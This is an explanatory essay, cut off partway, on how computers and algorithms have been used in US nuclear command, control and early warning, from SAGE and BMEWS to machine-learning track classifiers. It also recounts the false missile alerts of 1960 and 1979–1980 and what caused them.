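# Automation in nuclear command and control, from early computers to machine learning, and what it means for assessing risk

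## What nuclear command and control does, and the kinds of algorithm it can use

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, computers, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders, or withholds, the use of nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states need some version of it. The American version is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 ground, air and space systems, spread across several services and commands. The Pentagon is replacing many of them.

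Computers have done routine work in nuclear command and control systems since the 1950s, such as tracking objects, calculating where a missile will land, and formatting and passing on messages. Engineers once wrote every rule by hand, but now they can also train a model on data, and the training determines how it behaves. How well anyone can predict the software's output depends heavily on which method the engineers used, and so does any estimate of the risk the software adds.

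### From a missile launch to an order

The United States has published more about its procedure than any other nuclear power. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, expects the first sign of a ballistic missile attack to come from one group of these satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System. Later in the flight, the missile comes within range of large ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which measure its path. US practice calls for independent evidence from both kinds of sensor, known as "dual phenomenology", because a heat sensor and a radar are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time.

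The satellite alert goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes how analysts there check that the detection is legitimate, look for the matching radar track, and validate the calculated trajectory and target. If they believe the threat is real, they immediately report it to military and political leaders, but they cut the notification short if they think it is an error. Everything up to this point is early warning, the part of NC3 used to detect launches and judge whether an attack is under way.

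Officials next hold a threat conference on the warning data, and if the signs of a launch grow stronger, they convene a missile attack conference to decide on a response. In November 1979, when a training tape at NORAD produced a false picture of a Soviet attack, the officers involved went no further than the threat conference. A president who decides to strike proves his identity with codes on a card he keeps on or near him, and chooses from options that planners have prepared. The Pentagon's command centre sends the choice as an emergency action message, a short encrypted code, by several routes at once, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews authenticate the message before they act on it, and no one can carry it out alone.

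The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, sorts all of this into five functions:

1. detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means working out what is coming, from where, and at what;
2. adaptive nuclear planning, or revising the strike options as a crisis develops;
3. decision-making conferencing;
4. receiving and executing presidential orders;
5. enabling the management and direction of forces.

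All five must meet a requirement that specialists call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. Hays gives the official names, positive control and negative control. The two conflict because any lock or check that stops an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one. Hays points out that the designers of permissive action links, the electronic locks on most US warheads, slowed the process on purpose. Warning involves a similar trade-off, since sensors sensitive enough never to miss an attack will also raise more false alarms.

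The shortage of time makes this much harder. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons arrive. Hays estimates that there would be 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only a few minutes for missiles from nearby submarines. Detection and assessment take up the beginning of that period, and sending the order and launching take up the end. The president has less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to an estimate reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Hruby and Miller give a looser figure of about 15 minutes.

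Whether a president has to decide within those minutes is a separate question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that critics of the posture see the greatest risk of miscalculation in the combination of one person's sole authority and the option to fire on warning. Its defenders answer that no rule obliges a president to fire on warning, and that enough US forces would survive a first strike to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service (2020) made a similar point about the Cold War, when a president could choose to wait because bombers could leave their bases early and submarines could ride out an attack. Still, the option exists, and the US government deliberately leaves unclear how it would use it. Hays distinguishes launching on confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations ("launch under attack"), and riding out the whole strike before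 replying. Other writers use "launch under attack" to mean firing on warning, so the phrase's meaning depends on the source.

The shortage of time is a large part of the case for more capable software. If a computer finishes an assessment two minutes sooner, the president has two more minutes to decide, unless people need that time to check the computer's work.

### Automating a task and delegating a decision

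Automating a task means having a machine carry out a step that people used to do, whereas delegating a decision means letting the machine's output take effect with nobody in a position to reject it. For example, calculating an impact point is fully automated, but that doesn't determine whether a person or a machine decides how to respond.

Specialists classify these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system runs under the supervision of a person who can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts alone. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. That promise is broad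 because "informing" includes early warning. Five years earlier, according to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of Northern Command, had argued before Congress for the weaker standard of humans on the loop in missile detection, to gain the speed of machines.

In the Russian system, as Hruby and Miller describe it, an automated warning goes straight to the leadership when the detection system records a launch. The officer on duty reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is a mistake and should go no further. In Colorado, analysts assess the warning before it is reported to leaders, whereas the Russian officer is objecting to a message that the system has already sent. Both countries can truthfully say that people remain involved and that no computer decides to launch.

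Decision-support software selects, interprets or recommends while a person decides, which places it between plain calculation and delegated decision. Within decision support, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, distinguishes detecting a launch, which software may do well, from judging whether the launch is a real threat, which takes political and military context that the software may lack. Agahi describes present US systems as semi-automated, because they detect and track while operators interpret.

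The distinction is less clear for filtering. Suppose a program removes doubtful tracks before they reach an operator's screen. Formally, it has only automated a chore. But if one of those tracks was a missile, the program removed it without anyone knowing there was a decision to approve. Even when people do give approval, it can be a weak check. Hruby and Miller cite research suggesting that people who distrust a machine at first may come over time to accept its output even against their own expert judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

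### One hot spot, five kinds of algorithm

An algorithm class is a group of methods that produce their outputs in the same basic way. The differences between classes are easiest to see when they are applied to the same problem, such as deciding whether a hot spot detected by a satellite's infrared sensor is a missile.

It usually isn't. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official article from the US Space Force's procurement arm, Space Systems Command, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real one. If both numbers describe the same stream of data, that makes about five real events a month. Any method has to find those five among thousands of impostors. (The rules and inputs below are illustrations, except where a source describes an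 actual project.)

The simplest method raises an alert when the measured intensity $I$ exceeds a fixed threshold $T$. An engineer chooses $T$ after measuring how bright the background normally gets, which takes little data, and anyone who knows $I$ and $T$ can predict and explain the result. But a single threshold cannot separate a dim missile from a bright reflection. Raising $T$ reduces false alarms but eventually makes the software miss real missiles. American engineers moved beyond this method fairly early. According to Hays, warning satellites of the 1970s already relied on automated recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter.

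An expert system replaces the single number with many if-then rules taken from human specialists. One rule might be that a moving spot that persists over several scans and lies near a known missile field is probably a launch. Another might lower the confidence when the sun's angle produces glare. The program can list the rules it applied, so an operator can find the one that led to a bad conclusion. Building the system takes a great deal of work by the specialists and the engineers who write down their reasoning, but comparatively few recorded examples. With thousands of rules, it becomes hard to predict how they will combine, though the same facts still produce the same answer. The system fails when a situation arises that no rule covers, which Hruby and Miller call brittle failure.

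Fixed thresholds and expert systems are both rule-based systems, in which people write the rules and thresholds that determine the outputs. Rule-based systems are the best-established family in NC3. Vladislav Chernavskikh, in a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2024), writes that early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify a missile's launch and trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. He also lists secure message transmission and rapid missile targeting among its uses. Definitions of expert systems vary, though. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe them as programs that use machine learning and improve with experience. Classic expert systems do neither, and the older meaning is more useful for telling the classes apart.

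With early machine learning, people still choose what to measure, but they no longer decide how much each measurement counts. Suppose they pick speed, altitude, duration and rate of brightening as the features $x_1$ to $x_4$. A simple classifier then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3+w_4x_4)}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the track is a missile. Training adjusts the weights $w$ until the formula fits a collection of past tracks that people have labelled real or false. People then choose the value of $p$ above which an operator gets an alert. Small neural networks belong to this class too, if they work from features that people selected. In a model this small an analyst can read the weights and see, for instance, that altitude counts for more than duration. It is harder to say how the formula will do on a missile that flies unlike anything in the collection.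 A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift, and a good score on past tracks is no protection against it.

Space Systems Command's own project looks like this. Sodders describes algorithms that assess dozens of features, among them motion, speed and altitude, to label events real or false as they come in. A proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks found that the method could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. (The article does not name the algorithm, so a deep network working on those features is possible.)

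That is a good result, but removing 80 per cent of the 1,200 false alarms for each real event still leaves 240, so a remaining alert is false more than 99 times in 100. Operators have far fewer alerts to check, but they need the radar as much as before. The claim about real events also depends on how many of them the study included. If real and false tracks appeared in their everyday proportions, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones, and missing none of them would be statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 3.5 per cent. Sodders does not give the proportions. The study may well have used many more real tracks, which would make the evidence stronger.

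Deep learning does not use hand-picked features. Engineers choose the design of a many-layered neural network, the training examples and the measure of success. The examples are raw or lightly processed infrared images, each labelled "missile" or "not missile". Training sets the network's millions of internal parameters so that its successive layers detect patterns that help to separate the two. This can catch patterns that no specialist thought to write down, but it requires many more examples, and launches are rare, especially of new missile types. Hruby and Miller suggest that physical models of rocket combustion could supply simulated data to fill the gap, but the network's performance on those missiles would then be limited by the simulation's accuracy.

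A trained network is predictable in the narrow sense that it normally gives the same answer to the same image. Its answer to a new image generally can't be known without running it. Explaining how the network works is even harder. An engineer can print every parameter, but Hruby and Miller note that it may be impossible to establish why training arrived at those values. Slight, deliberate changes to an image can also make a network mislabel it.

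A language model would probably do a different job. This is a large deep-learning model, trained mainly on text, that can answer questions, summarise, plan and operate other software. Some newer ones accept images, but the natural use here is to have the model summarise written material such as the infrared alert, the radar report, an intelligence note about troop movements and last week's notice of a missile test. Its behaviour depends on the enormous body of general text it was trained on, further training on a smaller and more specialised set, and the wording of the request and the reports. Much of its attraction is that it doesn't need an archive of labelled launches, since a crisis may not resemble anything in such an archive.

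A language model's output is also the hardest of the five to predict. Rewording the request can change the answer, and many models include some randomness, so the same request can produce two different summaries. The model will give reasons if asked, and they may be helpful, but they are also generated text, whereas an expert system's list of rules is a record of what the program did. While a badly set threshold produces a wrong alert, a summary that leaves out the notice of the missile test produces a fluent but wrong account of the situation. That error bears directly on Agahi's harder problem of whether the launch is a threat.

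Real systems can mix these classes. A threshold might pick out candidate spots, a classifier might rank them, and fixed rules might determine who gets the message. It is therefore more informative to ask which class does which task, and what happens next if the output is wrong, than to ask whether a country "uses AI" in its NC3. If AI includes rule-based software, the answer to that last question has been yes for decades.

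Predictability matters so much here partly because of certification, the Pentagon's formal process for checking that an NC3 system will perform exactly as intended. The infrared warning satellites have been certified. Engineers can show fairly directly that a fixed threshold behaves as intended. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that using models that learn from data in early warning would require transparent systems and protocols for validating them, and that neither yet existed.

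### What the public record can show

Outsiders cannot check most of this directly. Hays notes that the directives governing NC3 certification are classified, and Chernavskikh calls information on how states plan to combine AI with nuclear systems "severely limited". Hruby and Miller say that most of the applications they discuss are hypothetical, inferred from what is known about AI and nuclear systems.

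Official announcements don't always show which kind of algorithm a system uses. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted new missile-warning software into service. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance* describes it as more accurate, faster and "more automated" with the infrared sensors. That description could fit either better hand-written rules or a deep network. The false-track classifier's method is fairly clear, but whether it is in service is not. Space Systems Command planned to have it in service by early 2025, yet Agahi, writing in November 2026 about what appears to be the same project, still describes it as something the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024.

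The public record is also mostly American. Congress holds public hearings and commissions research, and the Pentagon publishes policy reviews and advertises some of its projects. Hruby and Miller could find little on how Russia's warning system processes its data beyond an anniversary video from 2021, in which a computer plots the path of a missile from the United States on a digital map. China does not disclose how its warning system detects a launch or whom it notifies. A method that appears only in American sources may therefore be in use elsewhere, and the lack of published information from Russia or China is only weak evidence about whether they use it.

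## 1950s to 1970s: computers take over tracking, calculation and message handling

The US military's first use of computers in nuclear warning was to track aircraft. In the early 1950s, radar operators read aircraft positions off a screen and reported them by voice, and someone else marked them on a plotting board. *Sage*, an account by three engineers who worked on the computerised replacement (Everett, Zraket and Bennington), describes the old methods as almost identical to those of the Second World War. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h would travel about 17 km for every minute spent reporting and plotting its position, and a large raid would have given the plotters hundreds of positions to mark at once. An Air Force film warned that supersonic bombers "could be in on us before we could determine their tracks" (Computer History Museum transcript, 2017).

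George Valley, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), visited one of these radar stations as an Air Force adviser. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, he found that its wartime equipment was unsuitable for detecting long-range aircraft and its operators had little training in air defence. He and his colleague Jay Forrester worked out the basic ideas of the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which used computers to combine data from many radars. A prototype on Cape Cod could follow only 32 tracks, but the Air Force was impressed enough to order the full system. The first parts entered service in mid-1958, according to *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for SAGE's later backup system.

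SAGE was an air-defence network used to watch for nuclear bombers, and it had no part in ordering nuclear strikes. Later missile-warning computers did much the same work on faster targets.

### From a radar return to an interceptor

The Air Force divided the country into sectors, each with a direction centre. Everett and his co-authors expected about thirty centres, while the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes a network of 23 linked sites across the United States and Canada. A centre's computer had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and ran a program of 75,000 instructions.

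Equipment at the radar site turned each return into a digital message and sent it down a telephone line at 1,300 pulses per second. A magnetic drum at the direction centre stored the message and its arrival time. The computer needed the time because it might not process the message for several seconds, and the aircraft would have moved by then. The computer converted each position into coordinates shared by the whole sector, so that one aircraft detected by two radars would not appear as two. The program then used the position to update a track, which was a stored estimate of an aircraft's position, speed and direction.

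Once an officer had committed a weapon, the computer calculated a point of interception and sent guidance by data link to the fighter or missile. It revised the guidance as new radar returns came in. If the target flew out of the sector, the computer automatically passed the target's track to the neighbouring centre.

More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre. They decided whether an aircraft was hostile and which weapons to use against it. The computer stored the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft to help with identification. An operator could also point a light gun at a blip on the screen to give it an identification number. Everett and colleagues thought that people could recognise some patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the time.

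Operators made these judgements from data that the software had summarised and filtered for each console. The software could also put an urgent display on an operator's screen without a request, or reject a keyboard entry and show the reason on a small second screen. The name "semi-automatic" was fair because people made the tactical decisions, but they could only make them about tracks that the software had kept and displayed.

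### A tracking filter worked by hand

A tracking filter is a program that turns separate radar readings into a track. The example below is one of the simplest kinds and is not SAGE's own code.

Suppose the current estimate puts an object at an altitude of $h = 200$ km, climbing at $v = 2$ km/s, and the next radar reading comes $\Delta t = 5$ seconds later. The filter first predicts where the object should be by then:

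$$h_{\text{pred}} = h + v\,\Delta t = 200 + 2 \times 5 = 210 \text{ km}$$

The radar reads 213 km, so the prediction was 3 km too low. The filter doesn't simply adopt the new reading, because radar readings contain errors too. It moves part of the way towards it, using two gains that an engineer has fixed in advance, here $\alpha = 0.5$ for altitude and $\beta = 0.4$ for speed:

$$h_{\text{new}} = 210 + 0.5 \times 3 = 211.5 \text{ km}$$

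$$v_{\text{new}} = 2 + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{5} = 2.24 \text{ km/s}$$

The second line includes the fraction because an object that is 3 km higher than expected after 5 seconds may have been climbing 0.6 km/s faster than the filter's estimate. The filter adds 40 per cent of that difference to its estimate of the speed. It will predict 222.7 km for the next reading, 5 seconds later.

Anyone can check each of these steps by hand. If the output looks wrong, an engineer can find out whether the old estimate, the reading or the gains caused the error. The effect of a change is also easy to work out beforehand. Higher gains make the filter follow a real manoeuvre sooner, but they also let a bad reading throw it further off. If the radar had wrongly read 240 km, for example, the same filter would have jumped to 225 km and 4.4 km/s. An engineer could prevent this with a rule that discards any reading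 more than 10 km from the prediction, but the rule would sometimes discard a true reading from an object that had suddenly accelerated.

Repeated updating also limits the effect of a bad reading, which fades as good ones follow. Everett and colleagues made a similar point about SAGE, where most operations ran in a feedback loop that corrected nearly all temporary errors. They worried more about the computer stopping altogether, which would have left the sector without air defence. Each centre therefore had two complete machines, and the active one copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute.

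The filter will produce a smooth track for anything that returns a consistent series of echoes, but it cannot identify the object.

### Fifteen minutes' warning of a missile

SAGE was complete by December 1961, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Pentagon that stayed classified until 1992. The Computer History Museum dates full operation to 1963. By either date, the main threat was shifting from bombers to missiles, which cut warning time from hours to minutes.

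Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history from the Air Force's Air Defense Command, traces the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to a June 1955 proposal for three northern radar sites. The Air Force shelved the idea because of its estimated cost of $1.3 billion, then revived it within weeks of the launch of Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, in October 1957.

Planners expected a Soviet missile to take between 33 and 46 minutes to reach the United States. Manual plotting was too slow for this, but computers could predict a missile's path more easily than a bomber's, because a bomber can turn at any time, while a ballistic missile follows an arc that gravity largely determines once its engines stop. A few good position fixes are therefore enough to calculate where it will land. The planners hoped to predict the impact point to within a 300-mile radius at least 15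 minutes before impact. The prediction could hardly be much more precise, because a small error in measured speed causes a position error that grows throughout the flight. Even ignoring gravity, an error of 0.1 km/s puts the predicted position 120 km out after 20 minutes.

The site at Thule in Greenland had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each projected two flat fans of radar energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. An object rising from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and computers at the site used the measurements to estimate its path. A separate tracking radar could then lock on to the object to refine the impact prediction and weed out false alarms. The results travelled over two independent routes to NORAD in Colorado, where displays showed the calculated launch and impact areas and the minutes left until the next impact.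 NORAD's computers passed nearly all of this information to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The whole process was normally automatic, with a manual method in reserve.

Thule began initial operation at the end of September 1960. Clear, in Alaska, followed in 1961, and Fylingdales, in England, in September 1963. The three sites together cost about $900 million.

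The 15 minutes of warning mattered most for the bombers, which could survive an attack only by taking off before it arrived. SAC made 15 minutes the standard for aircraft on ground alert. Wainstein and colleagues point out that SAC could launch bombers on ambiguous evidence and recall them later, an option it did not have with missiles. A false alarm from BMEWS could therefore send bombers into the air without committing anyone to a strike.

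### The moon alarm of 5 October 1960

The first serious false alarm came within days, on 5 October 1960, when the moon rose in front of Thule's radars and the alarm level at NORAD went to five, the highest at the time.

Radar echoes from the moon looked just like those from much nearer missiles, according to Time's *Science*, a magazine profile of the engineer who managed the BMEWS project. A radar that times each echo from its most recent pulse will read a very late echo as a nearby object. Time gives the moon's distance as about 240,000 miles and a pulse's round trip as 2.6 seconds, while echoes from missiles within the BMEWS radar's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles return in about 0.03 seconds.

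Other features of the data did not fit an attack. Ray records that the object took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one. At a range of 2,000 km, the fans are about 120 km apart in height, a distance the climbing object in the filter example would cover in about a minute. The computers also never produced an impact prediction, which Ray says is why NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues add that SAC did too.

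Popular versions are much more alarming. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the radar signalled a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, though he also notes that accounts of the reaction conflict. *Brightness Falls from the Air* describes SAC going to full readiness while terrified visitors wait in a side office under Cheyenne Mountain. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir by a technician who worked at Thule, says the mountain's doors were locked for several hours. There is good reason to distrust the more dramatic details, because NORAD's complex in the mountain only became operational in 1966, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. The two official histories are not wholly independent, since the later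 study drew on the armed services' own histories, and a military command has some interest in presenting itself as calm. Still, both were written for internal use, and they agree that the impact prediction was missing.

The BMEWS specification called for protection against false alarms, but the sources it named were meteors and atmospheric effects. If the designers did not have the moon in mind, an engineer could have checked every line of the program against the specification and found nothing wrong. Engineers can inspect a rule-based system to learn what it will do with a given input, but not which inputs it will receive.

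Thule was also incomplete. Construction of its tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms, began only that month, and the Air Force did not declare the site fit for automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

Once the engineers knew the cause, they solved the problem quickly. McManus describes a "Moon Gater" that changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half, so that they were no longer tuned to an echo by the time it came back from the moon. Technicians switched it on when they expected the moon to rise in a radar's sector. Passing vehicles and test equipment near the antennas later caused false reports too, so the staff fitted the vehicles with suppression kits and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and Clear, until another modification in July 1961 screened them out. Each remedy was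 specific and easy to understand, but came after a false alarm showed it was needed.

### Launch orders and war plans

During a Strategic Air Command (SAC) exercise in August 1957, messages backed up in Japan and the Middle East on the communications network that SAC shared with the rest of the Air Force. SAC asked for more teletype channels, and its commander complained that it was foolish to spend billions on a strike force and then deny it the communications needed to control it. According to Wainstein and colleagues, SAC needed more sophisticated data processing and displays as it put more bombers on 15-minute alert, but the effort to develop them ran into repeated problems and failures.

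The launch order is simple by design. As Carter explains in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985), the emergency action message has a fixed format. A machine can therefore check and forward it without interpreting it, and its shortness suits the slow radio channels to submarines. As a further safeguard, bombers already in the air flew to assigned waiting points and turned back unless they received an order to continue, so if communications failed, they would have returned without attacking.

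Defense Secretary Thomas Gates centralized war planning in August 1960 by setting up a joint staff at SAC headquarters, initially proposed at 269 people. The staff was to produce one target list and one Single Integrated Operational Plan covering the Air Force's bombers and missiles and the Navy's weapons, including the new Polaris submarines. Computers are well suited to matching weapons to targets and checking for timing conflicts, but how much of this work they did in the early years is harder to establish than their role in processing radar data.

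By the later 1960s, the war plan gave the president several options, but the warning computers provided little information for choosing between them. A presidential handbook listed options for striking only nuclear forces, or other military targets and cities as well, and for including or excluding China. Wainstein and colleagues report that in exercises, leaders facing these choices had little more than a rough count of incoming warheads and their approximate impact times and areas. The infrared satellites that entered service in 1971 could extend the warning of an attack over the pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27, and help to show what kind of attack it was.

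### WWMCCS and the 427M system

NORAD now had to combine data from BMEWS, the satellites and eight modified SAGE radars on the coasts. The coastal radars gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines. NORAD began to network these systems in 1972, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) comprised the command posts, communications and computers through which the Pentagon directed its forces. Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (2000) describes its elements as too numerous to cover fully in one book. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a programme to give the major commands the same type of computer. GAO counted 35 of these Honeywell machines at 27 sites, under a contract signed in October 1971. GAO's *The World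 Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980) repeats its earlier criticism that the computer programme lacked effective management and did not respond to operational needs, and notes that the vendor generally agreed.

NORAD had been planning new computers of its own since 1966, under a programme called 427M. It had three main parts:

- The Communications System Segment formatted messages, converted them between line codes and routed them to and from every sensor and command post. GAO considered it the most critical part, because everything else depended on it.
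- The NORAD Computer System processed and displayed missile warnings, reports of nuclear explosions and aircraft tracks.
- The Space Computational Center tracked satellites and predicted where falling ones would come down.

The whole system grew to 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, over 130 times as many as the program in a SAGE direction centre. Engineers could still read any part of the code, but no one person could have held all of it in mind.

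NORAD concluded early on that the standard WWMCCS computers would be inadequate, but the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs required it to use them. The machines had not been designed for real-time work, in which results must be ready by a deadline set by outside events, so programmers had to write more complicated software to produce results in time. This extra work cost nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources. Because it lacked computing capacity, NORAD postponed 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. It had also planned to track every object in space with highly accurate algorithms, but the hardware could not run them for most of the more than 4,000 objects, so NORAD used less accurate ones for those.

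Poor management made the programme's problems worse. In 1975 the work involved eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The first contract dated from early 1972, and by September 1978 the programme was more than $100 million over budget, according to GAO's *NORAD's Information Processing Improvement Program* (1978). The planned date for initial operation slipped from 1976 to November 1981. The computers also lacked an uninterruptible power supply.

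The Air Force knew about these problems. GAO had urged it to exempt NORAD from using the standard machines in future, redesign the major systems and improve the power supply, but no effective action followed. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) records that the Air Force "accepted the deficient system in September 1979", two months before the first of the 427M system's widely publicised false warnings of attack.

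## 1979 to 1983: false warnings of attack and what caused them

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack on North America. The National Security Archive puts the number of Soviet missiles at 1,400. The computers automatically passed the warning to SAC's headquarters in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, as their designers intended.

### Test data on live screens

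In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the event to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. According to Brown, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon noticed in less than a minute that some signs did not fit a real attack. NORAD's display included more than 200 missiles fired from submarines. The radars and infrared satellites were working normally, but the radars had detected none of these missiles and the satellites had registered no launches. The officers could check this because critical sensor data also reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.

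Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the one that includes the president, and dismissed the warning in under six minutes. But the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data was on the live system for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD declared that no attack was under way.

Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Carter wrote on the memorandum that the incident was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard about it immediately, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. The Soviet leader, Leonid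 Brezhnev, sent Carter a private message calling the false alert "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The best-known story told about this alarm may describe a later one. Robert Gates, a future CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, called back to report 2,200, and then called off the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. The Archive's 2012 account places these calls on 9 November. But on 3 June 1980 Odom wrote that he had monitored a warning conference "last night". A false alarm had begun in the early hours of that day, and the figure of 2,200 resembles the false numbers it produced.

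Software simulating a Soviet attack, which staff were using to test the 427M computers, somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds.

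Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the system as real. On 5 March 1980 the computer at a new coastal radar treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, acting on a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that a general was monitoring each test. Staff recognised both errors quickly and no forces reacted. Brown's rule had covered only one of the ways test data could reach the live system.

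### A faulty chip and a stream of 2s

The next false warnings came from a hardware fault. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer put the main computers' results into message form. One of its chips failed and turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit can change one into the other.

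The first incident, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, apparently detected by the northern BMEWS radars, and the only response was to start a technical investigation. Brown described it to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), along with the two more serious incidents that followed.

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC took this step even when the data were ambiguous, to protect the bombers. According to the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), SAC's procedure ran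 in parallel with the warning conferences, so the crews did not have to wait for a conference.

The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen began to show a warning from BMEWS of 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

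By then officers at the command posts no longer believed the numbers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, gives their three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. NORAD's own warning screen showed nothing false because its data came by another route, so NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

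The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post in Hawaii prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft had taxied into position near Washington before the Pentagon told its crew to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

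In Brown's timeline, the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, writes that the alert lasted only 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Brown is more likely to be right, because he wrote within days of the event and timed each step.

NORAD's engineers then changed the software to detect a repeat of the error and interrupt the false transmission. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), calls this a "software trap" and dates it to 4 June. The engineers also set up the computers exactly as they had been on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault. They did so at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, but on live lines. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles as detected by BMEWS, and its crews started their engines again.

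Brown told Carter that the trap had not immediately identified the error, but he did not explain why. The fact sheet of 4 June still listed the cause as undetermined, so the engineers probably wrote the trap before they knew which component had failed. Two explanations are possible, but both are guesses. The trap may have been designed to detect the number patterns of 3 June, which began with submarine missiles, and so could have missed a burst that began with 2,000 from BMEWS. Or it may have checked the data before they reached the multiplexer and found nothing wrong.

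The second false warning drew a smaller response. The duty officers held a missile display conference, the lowest level of conference, two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the numbers. The president's command aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

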